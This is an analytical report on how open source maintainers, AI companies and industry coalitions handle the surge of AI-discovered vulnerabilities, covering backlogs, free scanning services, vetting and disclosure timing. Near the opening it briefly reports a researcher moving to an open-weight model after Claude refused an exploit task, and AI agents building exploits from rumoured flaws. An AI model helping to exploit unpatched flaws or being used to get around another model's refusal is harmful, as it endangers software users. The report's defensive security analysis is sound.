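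Websites attract automated probes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's experiment is more convincing. He gave AI agents only a rough idea of the problem, and they found a way to exploit it before the public patch was available. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. He concludes that if "just the rumour" of a flaw is enough for attackers, open source projects must change how they respond (quoted in Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster patching and release.

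His argument is strongest for projects that discuss patches in public. Curl's security team can prepare a serious fix privately, and so can the image library's author, who works alone. But neither can hide the fix once it is released, and releasing faster is hardest for a maintainer with two free evenings a week. Ament and colleagues likewise advise projects to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, which works best when the same organisation writes the fix and delivers it to users.

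### A backlog that grew by 18 a day

Anthropic's counts give a rough idea of how well open source projects used the time. Anthropic published one set on 22 May and another on 2 November, 164 days later.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 | 21.3 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 532 | 3.2 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 | 18.0 |

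The number of reports without a known patch almost tripled. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear them.

The backlog grew mostly because the reports went to more projects, 680 in November compared with 281 in May. The backlog per project rose only from 5.3 to 6.6, and the share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. Many of the newly added projects had little head start, and some got their first report after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3.

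Uncounted patches can't explain the growth, because Anthropic would have to have missed more than five patches for every one it counted. If half the new reports were duplicates or bugs that don't need fixing, about 10.6 a day would still need a patch. The growth could also be larger than it appears, because the May count may include duplicates that Anthropic later removed.

Recent reports are a more serious problem for the calculation, because some backlog is normal when reporting speeds up. The fix rate may also rise as projects get help. But many users won't have installed the fixes that Anthropic counts.

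### When a delay helps volunteers

Delaying wider release gives a maintainer more time, but how much that helps depends on how fast new reports arrive. If she has B flaws to fix, fixes c a week and receives r new ones a week, she will clear her backlog in

weeks to clear = B / (c − r)

provided that c is larger than r. If it isn't, she never will.

Suppose the image library's author starts with twelve flaws to fix. A firm takes six weeks to check them before they reach her. Once she has fixed them, the three products between her and the utility take six weeks in total to update, one after another, and the utility takes four weeks to install the result. The table shows the time until the utility is running all the fixes. The figures are invented.

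| New valid flaws per week | Alone, one fix a week | With help, three fixes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 0.5 | 40 weeks | About 21 weeks |
| 1 | Never | 22 weeks |

A head start of four to seven months is roughly 17 to 30 weeks. Working alone, she finishes in time only if the head start is near the long end and no new reports arrive. If none arrive, an extra month or two of delay could give her enough time to finish. Once one valid flaw arrives every week, a longer delay only lets her queue of repairs grow, while help keeps the total repair time at 22 weeks. She can still reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws first, because a head start too short to fix all twelve may be long enough to fix the two that matter most.

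A delay might also protect a maintainer from some reports, because fewer strangers would have a strong model to scan her code. That protection is already weak. Craig-Wood says rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

Delay most harms defenders who could repair their own systems but weren't selected. R Street describes a bank that scans its source code and fixes what it finds before an attacker with the same model can get in. This is a good argument for giving banks access, but it assumes that the defender has engineers and controls the software. The bank doesn't control the image library.

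R Street also points out that the flaws "were already there" before any model found them. On this view, the 4,458 reports without a known patch don't describe new dangers, and a maintainer is no safer for not knowing about a flaw. This is largely right, and finding a flaw also lets someone fix it, or at least warn users to turn off the affected feature.

A hidden flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, and a report can make that happen sooner. The finder may publish the flaw when the disclosure deadline passes, or someone may leak enough for an AI agent to work out the rest. Reporting quickly was clearly right for the dnsmasq flaw that four people found. But if only the strongest restricted model can find a flaw, reporting it with a 30-day deadline could leave users worse off than waiting until someone is free to write the patch.

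## Giving maintainers models or free scans

An AI company can help a maintainer directly by giving her a free account to run the model herself, or by running the model on her code and sending her the results. Anthropic does both. OpenAI gives out accounts and lets some maintainers use its scanning tool. None of these offers includes money, so the maintainer still does the repairs in her own time.

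### Free accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic opened Claude for Open Source, which gave maintainers six months of Claude Max 20x, a $200-a-month plan. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) lists the original conditions. Applicants had to be main maintainers of a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars (user bookmarks) or a million monthly npm downloads, and to have worked on it in the past three months. Anthropic planned to accept up to 10,000 people. At list price, 10,000 places would be worth $12 million, nearly as much as March's $12.5 million in cash for open source security.

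Dataconomy reported that applications would close on 30 June, but Anthropic was still inviting them in late November, on broader terms. Anthropic now offers six months of a plan called Claude Ultra to anyone who meets one of five conditions:

- maintaining a package with 500 dependent repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 monthly downloads
- being a listed maintainer in a recognised foundation or language project, such as the Linux kernel or Python's main implementation
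- having 100 changes accepted into other people's projects in the past year
- running a project that accepted changes from 20 outside contributors in the past year
- maintaining a project with an OpenSSF criticality score of at least 0.4.

Anthropic doesn't name a model or mention relaxed safeguards on the offer page. A maintainer who wants to prove a flaw is exploitable may therefore still need Defense Access, which requires photo ID.

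OpenAI followed in March with six free months of ChatGPT Pro, which also costs $200 a month and includes its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source*, projects can also get credits from a $1 million fund to automate jobs such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. OpenAI grants access to its scanning tool, Codex Security, case by case because of what its GPT-5.4 model can do, and considers only core maintainers who can change a project's code directly.

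An account can help maintainers repair flaws as well as find them. If the image library's author already has twelve reports, she could ask the model to reproduce each crash, draft the missing size check, and write tests that check that odd but harmless images still open. For a maintainer with a backlog of reports, this is probably more useful than another scan. But she has to spend some of her free evenings learning the tool, and her free access ends after six months, while people may run her library for another twenty years.

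### Do the popularity rules exclude obscure libraries?

Anthropic's first rules favoured famous projects, and the download route covered only JavaScript. The current rules are much better because they count dependents as well as downloads and accept figures from any package registry. The image library would still fail all five conditions. Few public packages use it directly, it belongs to no foundation, its criticality score was about 0.33, and its author has neither 20 outside contributors nor time to send 100 changes to other projects.

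She would qualify with the nine extra programmers from the earlier example, but they could already share her work. The fourth condition also favors projects that have more help, because a project that attracts 20 outside contributors a year is unlikely to depend on one tired person. Download counts also miss old system software like dnsmasq, which manufacturers copy into their devices.

Anthropic invites people who miss the thresholds to apply anyway if they maintain something "the ecosystem quietly depends on". OpenAI has a similar invitation and no published thresholds, although its form asks for stars, downloads or a reason why the project matters (Willison, 2026, *Codex for Open Source*). So neither company formally excludes an obscure library, but its author has to make the case herself, as she would to Alpha-Omega. Neither has published how many people it accepted this way, which would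 be the simplest test of whether the exception works.

Missing out on an account also matters less because anyone can buy a plan. By the earlier estimate, a thorough scan of her library would cost $150 to $375 in model use.

### How OSS Scanner works

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which repeatedly scans open source projects for free. It is modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz but uses language models to look for flaws. Anthropic started the service because it had too few people to review its models' findings, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

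According to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), a maintainer enrols a project by submitting a pull request (a proposed change) to a public repository that Anthropic runs. The request contains the address of the project's code, a contact address, and a file of instructions for building the project in an isolated environment. Someone at Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. The scan then runs without an internet connection.

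Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company considers how exposed a project is to remote attack, how many people and other projects use it, how old it is, how often it changes, how many stars it has, and its criticality score. New projects and forks don't usually qualify. The image library's exposure counts in its favor, because it opens files that strangers send, but it does badly on nearly all the other criteria.

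The first nine projects to enrol included Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, and libheif, which opens a common photo format. Another was nvm, which switches between versions of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. Jordan Harband has long been nvm's only maintainer. One-person projects can therefore get in, but Harband is not a typical maintainer because he is among the best-known JavaScript developers.

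Enrolled projects get a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and where possible includes a suggested patch and the change that introduced the problem. Other AI agents check the findings before they go out, but no person does. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that how often these scans run depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project. Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs might be malicious and how to rate severity.

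These unreviewed reports have no publication deadline. If a person at Anthropic later confirms a report, a 90-day deadline may start when the maintainer hears about it. Anthropic is shortening its usual deadlines in January, but it isn't clear whether the shorter ones will apply to confirmed OSS Scanner findings. A project can pause the reports or leave at any time with another pull request.

The agreement puts most of the risk on the maintainer. She must check every report and patch before acting on it, and keep each report secret until she has fixed the flaw it describes. Anthropic limits its total liability to $1,000. The secrecy rule seems flexible in practice, because Stenberg published all of curl's reports before the team had fixed all the bugs.

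### The test on 97 findings

Anthropic had penetration testers (people paid to attack systems with permission) assess 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had produced and rated high or critical. The findings came from 48 projects.

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's usual standard for a report | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but already known or a duplicate of another finding | 11 | 11% |
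| False | 1 | 1% |

This is a very good result. With a sample of 97, the true share of false findings could be as high as about 6%, but that would still be low. Cornelißen notes that the testers work for Anthropic and that the sample excludes the lower grades, where most of the tedious checking happens. Duplicates are real findings, but they also take up a maintainer's time, and about one report in eight would have given her nothing new to fix.

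Early users' experience fits both the test and Cornelißen's objection. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that 72 of the 74 reports his company received (97%) were valid, and that five (7%) became CVE records for recognised vulnerabilities, which is close to curl's result.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was more enthusiastic. He called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He particularly values a working exploit because an engineer can run it and confirm the flaw immediately.

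The 97 findings can't be used to predict the value of a batch like curl's. Anthropic had rated 44 of curl's 45 reports low and one medium, so none of them would have been in the test. *curl on OSS-Scanner* adds that 80% of the batch were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the other vulnerability reports curl received in 2026. Many were problems no user had run into. Yet Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have sent curl the same findings, one at a time.

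Anthropic also quotes Stenberg's praise for the report of September's serious curl flaw, but that report came from Luna Tong, so the praise is better evidence for a person working with the scanner than for the automatic service.

### A service for projects that can already keep up

Anthropic acknowledges that many projects receive more reports than they can handle. It built OSS Scanner for projects that are "already able to keep up" with confirmed reports of serious flaws and want to look for more. Cornelißen objects that this helps the projects that need it least. A library that two people maintain in the evenings has to wait until an Anthropic reviewer has time for it.

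At about 1,000 findings a month, their pace from April to October, reviewers would need more than two years to check the roughly 28,000 candidates waiting in November, even if Anthropic found no more. They take the most severe candidates first, so a dangerous flaw in a small library should wait much less, provided the model rated it correctly.

Anthropic may still be right about a lone volunteer. Suppose the scanner sends the image library's author 18 reports in the same proportions as curl's, including two vulnerabilities. Under the earlier assumptions, she has eight hours a week and needs an hour to assess a report and three to make a fix. Assessing all 18 would take her 18 hours and fixing the two vulnerabilities another six, or three weeks in total. If reviewers sent her only those two, she would need eight hours, or one week. She would also miss about 14 ordinary bugs, but they can wait.

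For reports it reviews before sending, Anthropic also considers how many reports a maintainer already has when deciding whom to contact. Each large project that accepts unreviewed reports should leave Anthropic's reviewers more time for small projects. This would partly answer Cornelißen's objection, although Anthropic hasn't promised to use the time that way.

Enrolment is less demanding than it looks, because no deadline starts running on an unreviewed report while the volunteer is away. But as Cornelißen points out, nobody follows up either, so a report of a serious flaw could stay unread in her inbox and the water utility would never hear of it.

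Even large projects may not know whether they can keep up. Cornelißen counts PostgreSQL, the database, among those that can. But Robert Haas, one of the developers who can approve changes to PostgreSQL, describes a project under strain in *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (2026). Between early April and late September 2026, the version being prepared for release received 1,169 changes, compared with 724 for its counterpart in the same months of 2025. The version before it received 433, up from 248. The developers removed three large features between late August and mid-September. At the end of October, Haas expected the new version in November at the earliest, whereas releases over the previous decade had come between mid-September and mid-October.

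Haas attributes this to the many people now using AI to find bugs in PostgreSQL, not to one company's scanner. He says fixing bugs has become easier too, but not by as much as finding them. The extra fixes are good for users, and a late release does fairly little harm. A volunteer has no features to postpone and would have to give up more evenings instead.

Anthropic's rule is hardest to apply to a project that nobody has examined. The image library's author has never received a report, so she can't know whether she could keep up. Scanning a small, stable library might produce only four findings, which she could handle in a week or two. It would make more sense for Anthropic to ask how many hours she has, run one scan, and send her the few most serious findings. If that went well, she could ask for the rest. The pause option lets her stop later scans, but it doesn't help with a first bundle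 of 45 findings.

### Checking who the maintainer is

The free subscriptions need little security vetting, because anyone can buy a similar plan. OpenAI's bans on reselling the benefit or claiming it under several names mostly protect its budget. Vetting matters more for tools that the public can't buy and for unpublished findings. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* let the company ask applicants to prove their identity, their role and their control over the repository, and let it withdraw any benefit at its sole discretion.

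A company can check a maintainer's identity, limit the tool to the maintainer's own projects, or keep the model to itself and send only the scan results. Each method handles some risks much better than others.

| Case | Identity check | Own repositories only | Results without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer who uses a pseudonym | Must reveal a legal name or stay out | Can take part | Can take part |
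| Thief with a maintainer's account | Usually fails | Can scan the victim's project | May receive the victim's reports |
| Infiltrator who is a real maintainer | May pass | Can scan the project they infiltrated | Gets its reports and may steer the scan |
| Foreign national | Easier to exclude | Not affected | Less likely to be affected |

#### Pseudonyms

People can start an open source project without giving a legal name, and some maintainers withhold theirs for good reasons, such as a disapproving employer or fear of harassment. OpenAI may reject incomplete information and accepts no duty to keep applications confidential beyond what its privacy policy and the law require, so a pseudonymous maintainer might reasonably not apply. OSS Scanner probably suits them better, since Anthropic checks whether the applicant is a core maintainer, and a public record of ten years' work on a project can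 show that without a passport. The company could also let an outside firm check the passport and pass on only the result.

#### Stolen accounts

An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's GitHub account can pass any test of whether the applicant controls the repository. In October, attackers held the tokens of two LiteLLM engineers at once. Checking applicants with a live selfie or a physical security key, as the companies already do in their cyber programmes, would stop most such attackers.

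This risk remains even if Anthropic keeps the model, because the reports are valuable too. Each may include a working way to trigger an unfixed flaw. A thief could get them by enrolling a project or changing its contact address. Enrolment is public, so the real maintainer might notice, but one with two free evenings a week could easily miss it. Anthropic could reduce the danger with little effort by confirming each new contact address through an older one, such as the address in the project's past releases.

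#### People who gain trust in order to abuse it

Jia Tan would probably have passed a check of his role, because he was a maintainer of xz before he added the backdoor. Requiring a photo ID might have deterred him, but if a government was behind him, it could have supplied a real passport.

Limiting him to his own project would have prevented some of the damage, since he could already sabotage xz but couldn't have used the tool on OpenSSL. Such a limit is harder to enforce for open source than for a bank's private code, because anyone may copy the image library into a new repository and truthfully claim to own that repository. OpenAI bars users from scanning code they "lack permission to review", but an open source licence arguably gives everyone permission. A company therefore has to check that the applicant maintains the original. Anthropic's rule against accepting forks helps here, even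 if it adopted the rule for other reasons.

Keeping the model in-house prevents an infiltrator from using it on other targets. According to TNW (2026), Anthropic designed the scanning product it gave business customers in August to give them no other access to Mythos. But an infiltrator could still misdirect a scan. Tan persuaded Google to turn off an OSS-Fuzz feature for xz, and OSS Scanner also accepts maintainers' guidance on what to test. Anthropic could occasionally run a scan that ignores this guidance. It could also send any sign of deliberate sabotage to the Linux distributions as well as to the enrolled contact, since in a one-person project that contact may be the attacker.

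#### Foreign nationals

The American order in June restricted who could use the models. A maintainer in Finland who only receives reports by email isn't using a model, so a similar order would be less likely to cut off those reports, though a government could write one broad enough to cover them. OpenAI's programme is void wherever the law prohibits it. Requiring proof of identity protects against thieves, but it also gives a company the information it would need to exclude people by nationality.

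Some foreign maintainers may also have to share what they receive with their governments. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the government within two days. That December, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for not promptly reporting the Log4j flaw to the ministry. A confidentiality clause can't override such rules, though it is less clear how they apply to volunteers.

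This is a fair reason for Anthropic to be careful about which unfixed flaws it sends to whom, and how early, but a weaker reason to leave out Chinese maintainers altogether. Their code is public, so a government with a strong model can look for the same flaws without asking the maintainers. An American hospital that runs the software still needs those maintainers to release the fix.

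## Shared teams that check reports and write fixes

A maintainer who accepts a free account or a free scan still has to write the fixes herself. Since May 2026, several groups of companies have offered the help of their security engineers, who use strong models to check findings and write patches. The maintainer then only has to review each patch and publish a release.

Some of the demand comes from companies that can now find more flaws than they can fix. Chainguard sells maintained copies of open source packages. Its head of security, Quincy Castro, said banks had come to the company with flaws they had found using frontier models but weren't equipped to fix (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

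### What the maintainer still has to do

Akrites, a coalition that the Linux Foundation launched in June, divides the work into four stages: intake, checking reports and removing duplicates, repair, and coordinated disclosure. Suppose a bank, an AI company and a student each report the missing size check in the image library. Akrites would receive all three reports privately, recognize that they describe the same flaw, and confirm that it affects the released version. An engineer would then write the size check, probably with a model's help, and test it on odd but harmless images.

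Francis Perron (2026), who directs Akrites' response team, described its approach on a security mailing list in August. By default, the team will have a patch ready before it discloses a flaw to a project, with exceptions for projects that work differently. Perron also said the team would try to involve maintainers early in writing the fixes. These aims conflict a little. A finished patch saves a maintainer the most time, but if nobody consulted her, she may dislike how it works and write her own.

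She still decides what goes into her library, so nothing reaches her users until she accepts a patch and publishes a release. Projects can also give Linux distributions the fix a little early through a private mailing list, so they have time to prepare and test their packages. One subscriber worried that Akrites would duplicate this list and split the community. Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle replied that the list deals only with the last of Akrites' four stages, and Perron confirmed that Akrites wants to use existing channels.

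Once a fix is out, the public record usually names whoever found the flaw. A bank might not want to be named, because attackers would learn which software it runs. Chainguard's coalition, Athena, accepts anonymous findings.

The earlier estimate was that the programmer would need 48 hours to check twelve reports and write and release the fixes. If a team checked the reports and wrote the patches, and she spent an hour reviewing each patch and two hours on one combined release, she would need 14 hours. At eight hours a week, she would finish in less than two weeks instead of six. These hours are invented, and reviewing a bad patch could easily take longer than writing a good one.

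### Akrites

Akrites began on 25 June with 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. Its founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Google, NVIDIA, Cisco, Citi, JPMorganChase, Ericsson and Vodafone among them, along with several companies that sell open source security. The Rust Foundation is the only founder that exists to support an open source project. SecurityWeek reports that the seed money came from Alpha-Omega.

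At launch, the Linux Foundation (2026) invited organisations that would contribute either engineers or money. By August, members had to provide both, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). Each must supply one to ten engineers and pay a fee for one of three tiers, with more benefits at higher tiers.

Together, the 19 founders therefore owe between 19 and 190 engineers. Akrites had received thousands of reports within two months. If it received 3,000 and its estimate that 30% are duplicates is right, 2,100 would remain, or about 110 per engineer with 19 engineers and 11 per engineer with 190.

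These engineers form a shared security incident response team, so maintainers deal with one group instead of dozens of separate bug finders. Their platform is based on VINCE, a tool for coordinating vulnerability disclosures that CERT/CC released in 2020. Akrites has added language models that spot duplicate reports and draft patches. In August, experts from member companies were testing the platform's security. Akrites plans to publish the finished platform's code so that other groups can run their own versions.

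Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, expected the platform to begin taking automated reports in September. There is apparently no public confirmation that it did, and no public count of the flaws it has fixed. A page by Chainguard, another founding member, lists news up to 5 November and still describes Akrites as "spinning up" its response team, though that sentence may be older than the news. Akrites' work could also be hard to see from outside, because it is confidential and each fix is released under the name of the software project being fixed. Without public results, it is too early to judge whether Akrites is succeeding or failing.

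### Packages that nobody maintains

A response team can't get a patch accepted if nobody is there to accept it. Akrites has promised to act as maintainer of last resort, writing and releasing fixes for critical packages that nobody maintains. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*, a July progress report, describes the job as looking after the package, shipping a fix for its current version, and handling disclosures until a real maintainer returns. Chainguard was still helping to set up this role when the report came out.

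Chainguard estimates that coordinated disclosure, even done well, might reach half of the projects at best. If that held for the roughly 500 projects in Athena's intake, about 250 would need someone other than their maintainers to release fixes. Chainguard presents the figure as a guess, and it benefits from the idea that maintainers can't be reached because it sells repaired packages.

It can be hard to tell whether anyone maintains a package. A team with an urgent flaw to fix might have taken over dnsmasq during Simon Kelley's long silence in 2020, or libexpat during Sebastian Pipping's "security vacation", although neither man had abandoned his project. Akrites' founding letter doesn't specify how long it would wait before taking over a package or who would decide.

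The team also needs a way to publish its fixes. If the image library's author disappeared, a package index could transfer the library's name to Akrites, and downstream users would get the fix as an ordinary update. This would give Akrites the same power over her users that Jia Tan had over users of xz, although Akrites' staff, unlike Tan, are publicly known. Publishing under a new name would leave her package unchanged, but the developers of the resizing package would have to notice the new library and switch to it before the fix could reach the water utility.

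### Patch the Planet, MDASH and what their counts measure

In August, the dashboard for Patch the Planet, the programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, showed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Trail of Bits listed 1,357 as "reported + confirmed", 213 as having a fix open, and 466 as merged, meaning the project had accepted the fix into its code.

The counts of 1,357, 213 and 466 add up to exactly 2,036, so they are almost certainly separate groups, and the 1,357 are the reports that didn't have a fix yet. On this reading, 67% is the share of reports without a fix, not the share that turned out to be real. Projects had merged fixes for 23% of the reports, and fixes for another 10% were waiting. Some of the reports without a fix will never need one, because the total includes reports closed during triage.

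That 23% is nearly twice the 12% of Anthropic's reports with a known patch, but it doesn't show that Patch the Planet is twice as effective. Patch the Planet works with 70 codebases in its programme, while Anthropic has written to 680 projects, many of which may not have expected to hear from it. The reports also differ in age, and newer reports have had less time to get a fix.

Filtering also changes the success rate. MDASH, the pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft sent 99 checked reports to six projects, discarded most of its raw findings before contacting any maintainer. If the projects fixed all 99, the rate would be 100% when measured against reports but under 5% when measured against raw findings. A programme can raise its rate by sending fewer reports, which may well be good for maintainers but makes the comparison misleading.

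The programmes may also count flaws differently. Many entries on Patch the Planet's dashboard are for scapy, a Python tool for creating and inspecting network traffic. Dozens describe much the same failure, in which a malformed message makes scapy stop recording. One programme might report these as a single weakness in how scapy handles bad input, while another might report fifty bugs and later fifty fixes.

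In its founding letter, Akrites promises to judge its success by how many systems have installed a patch. This is a better measure than the number of merged fixes, which doesn't show how many systems have installed them. But installations are much harder to count, especially when the library is inside a contractor's product.

### Who gets a fix first under Athena and Lightwell

Patch the Planet and Akrites aim to put each fix in the project's own code, where everyone can get it. Athena, which Chainguard launched in mid-June, does this too, but supplies repaired versions to its members first. The 28 organisations on its list include JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley, BNY, Cisco and Cloudflare.

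Members send their findings through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates, works out when each flaw entered the code, and builds a "hardened" version of the package with the flaws repaired. It has also joined Project Glasswing and now looks for flaws itself. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), a Chainguard post published in The Hacker News, reports that six hours with Mythos uncovered more than a dozen confirmed flaws in one project, most of which let an attacker run commands without logging in.

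Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* sets out who gets help and when:

| Who | When | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Athena members | 30 days before disclosure | A repaired version of the package |
| Security companies in Athena | Before disclosure | Details they can use to block attacks |
| Other Chainguard Libraries customers | Disclosure day | The patches members already have |
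| Everyone else, if only old versions are flawed | Disclosure day | A patch file to apply themselves |
| Everyone else, if the current version is flawed | When the project releases a fix | The project's new version |

Maintainers are the first to hear of a flaw under ordinary coordinated disclosure, but they hear late in this process. Chainguard describes handing a flaw to Akrites, which contacts the project, only after Chainguard has built the fix and its partners have begun blocking attacks. The image library's author might therefore learn of the missing size check after several banks have already replaced her code.

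Giving members the repair first may delay users who don't pay, depending on how quickly the maintainer could have acted. If she would have needed a month anyway, they lose nothing. But if she could have added the check in one evening, the water utility might wait up to 30 days longer than necessary for the first step towards its own update.

Chainguard's best reply is that some people would be protected without doing anything. Its partners include Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for a large share of the web and could block image files that misstate their size before they arrive. Chainguard gives the example of a rural water plant that can't patch in time. But the plant benefits only if its traffic passes through one of these partners or it runs a partner's security product.

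Users of old software versions may also benefit. Athena's first 50 disclosures, which began on 28 September, all involved "silent fixes", where a project had repaired a flaw in its current version but nobody had requested a CVE number. Security teams that rely on CVE records therefore had no warning that their older copies were vulnerable. Chainguard now publishes a patch and a machine-readable notice for each flaw, free for anyone to use. This could help many people because old versions tend to stay in use for years. After October's PHP flaws, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) noted that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

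Athena has so far disclosed little of what it holds. By September it had received more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches, so the first 50 disclosures covered at most 2.5% of the patches. Chainguard chose harmless findings for these disclosures to test the process before using it on anything dangerous. In July, Chainguard had expected the first fixes to reach maintainers that month.

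The number of patches hasn't obviously grown either. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reported that Athena had over 20,000 findings and more than 2,000 patches in late June. By September the findings had doubled, but the rounded patch figure was the same. Chainguard may not have updated that figure, since the company said that generating fixes "was never the bottleneck" and that disclosing them responsibly was the hard part.

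Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May, backed by $5 billion, is more openly a service for customers. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that its mission is to serve Red Hat's enterprise customers when the package versions they run are at risk. A company that can't move to a new version without breaking its systems would probably find a repaired old version worth paying for. The image library's author would gain little unless Red Hat also sent her the fix, because her current users mostly need a new release from her.

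Without early access, some members might not join, and the banks might keep their findings to themselves. A short period of early access in return for findings and engineers therefore seems defensible, as long as it doesn't delay the public fix. It would be easier to defend if the maintainer heard about the flaw on the first of the 30 days.

### Do members learn about unpublished flaws too early?

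The founders of Akrites concede in their letter that every additional party that holds an unpatched flaw raises the odds of a leak. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking a flaw before the fix is out. With three holders, such as the finder, the maintainer and one security firm, the chance of a leak is about 3%. With all 28 organisations in Athena, it is about 25%.

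Athena gives ordinary members combined, anonymised information and gives security partners more detail, but only about the kinds of flaw they say they can block. A person at Chainguard reviews each partner's application before any details go out.

But a repaired package can reveal a flaw even without a description. An attacker who got hold of a member's copy could compare it with the public version, much as GLM-5.3 did with Mozilla's published fixes. The attacker would have plenty of time, because members have their repaired versions for 30 days before disclosure.

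October's PHP flaws show that attackers can know about a flaw before its patch is released, even when the fix is supposed to be secret. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned about them. The attacker may have found them independently, and no evidence links the attempt to Athena or Akrites.

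Akrites replies that secrecy was already weak because dozens of companies were scanning the same libraries and filing separate reports. That is a good answer for flaws that many companies have found, since telling them adds no risk, but not for a flaw that only one member has found, because each additional member who learns of it adds risk. It would probably be safest to tell only the response team and the maintainer about such a flaw until a fix is ready, and to give others early details only if they can block attacks.

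### Do companies choose which flaws come first?

Members of these coalitions supply the findings, the money and the engineers, so they will influence which work gets done first. In its letter, Akrites promises to protect "critical" software but doesn't define the word. Its higher membership tiers bring more benefits, although Poireault doesn't report that these include priority for a member's own flaws.

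This influence could help the image library. A bank that scans everything it runs will find the library even inside private applications, which the criticality score doesn't count. The image library closely resembles the example in Chainguard's July report, a parsing library three levels down in other software that nobody thinks about until it breaks. One large bank with a good inventory could bring the image library to the team's attention without the library's author filling in a form.

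Chainguard points out that banks and rural water plants run many of the same components, so fixing what banks use protects the plants too. This is true of common libraries like OpenSSL, but less true of the medical records software OpenEMR, which banks have no reason to run. Neither coalition lists a hospital among its members. If members' findings set the order of work, software that only clinics, schools or councils use will probably come last.

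The response team could correct for this by reserving some of its engineers for flaws that outsiders report. Reserving a fifth of its 19 engineers would provide only about four people, but most one-person projects have no such help.

### A stranger's patch still needs a reviewer

Even a good patch can wait a long time to be merged. Of the 679 fixes that Patch the Planet had proposed or merged by August, 213 (31%) were still open. Some were probably recent, and a project may reasonably want changes, but the open fixes show that work remains after a fix is written, as Pipping and his outside helper found with libexpat.

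Chainguard reported in July that only about 6% of one major programme's findings had reached projects as fixes. It didn't name the programme, but Anthropic's count of known patches in May was also 6% of its reports. Anthropic was mostly sending reports rather than patches then, so sending ready-made patches might lead to fixes more often.

Chainguard has given two accounts of Athena's findings that are hard to reconcile. One describes many of the flaws as already repaired in the current version, which leaves engineers the easier job of adapting an existing fix. The other, *This Shit is Hard*, published in August, says the overwhelming majority have no upstream fix to adapt. The difference matters because a maintainer has to review an entirely new fix much more carefully.

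PHP shows how hard that review can be. According to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), follow-up work on a 2024 audit found early signs of the problem behind one of October's flaws. Developing a safe fix then took deep knowledge of PHP and difficult decisions about compatibility, reliability and third-party extensions. An outside engineer with a strong model could have proposed a patch much sooner, but someone who knew PHP well would still have had to judge which websites it might break.

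Akrites tries to address this by involving maintainers early and working through each project's existing process. Its engineers can also explain their tests and respond to comments, which an automated report doesn't do. This should help with small, clear repairs like the missing size check, where the programmer can read the whole patch in a few minutes. If a change affects how the library works, reviewing it may take her nearly as long as writing the fix herself.

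A team that stays with one group of projects could reduce this work, because its members would learn the code and the maintainers would get to know them. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an early attempt. The foundation used an Alpha-Omega grant to set up a security team for open source PHP projects. In its first month, the team asked developers what they needed most, recruited volunteers and began scanning. Because the team relies partly on volunteers, it may run short of their time, just like the projects it is trying to help.

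## Government roles in deciding who is helped first

Companies run most of the programmes that offer maintainers models, scans or engineers, and can change or end them at will. A government can affect who gets help in four ways. It can influence which organisations get a restricted model early. It can run a clearing house that collects reports of flaws from many finders and passes them to people who can act on them. It can pay for repairs, as Germany does through the Sovereign Tech Agency's grants. And it can place legal duties on companies whose products contain open source code. Since June 2026 the US government has worked mostly on early access and a clearing house, while the European Union has relied on legal duties.

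### Early access under the June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The NSA both protects American computer systems and spies on foreign ones.

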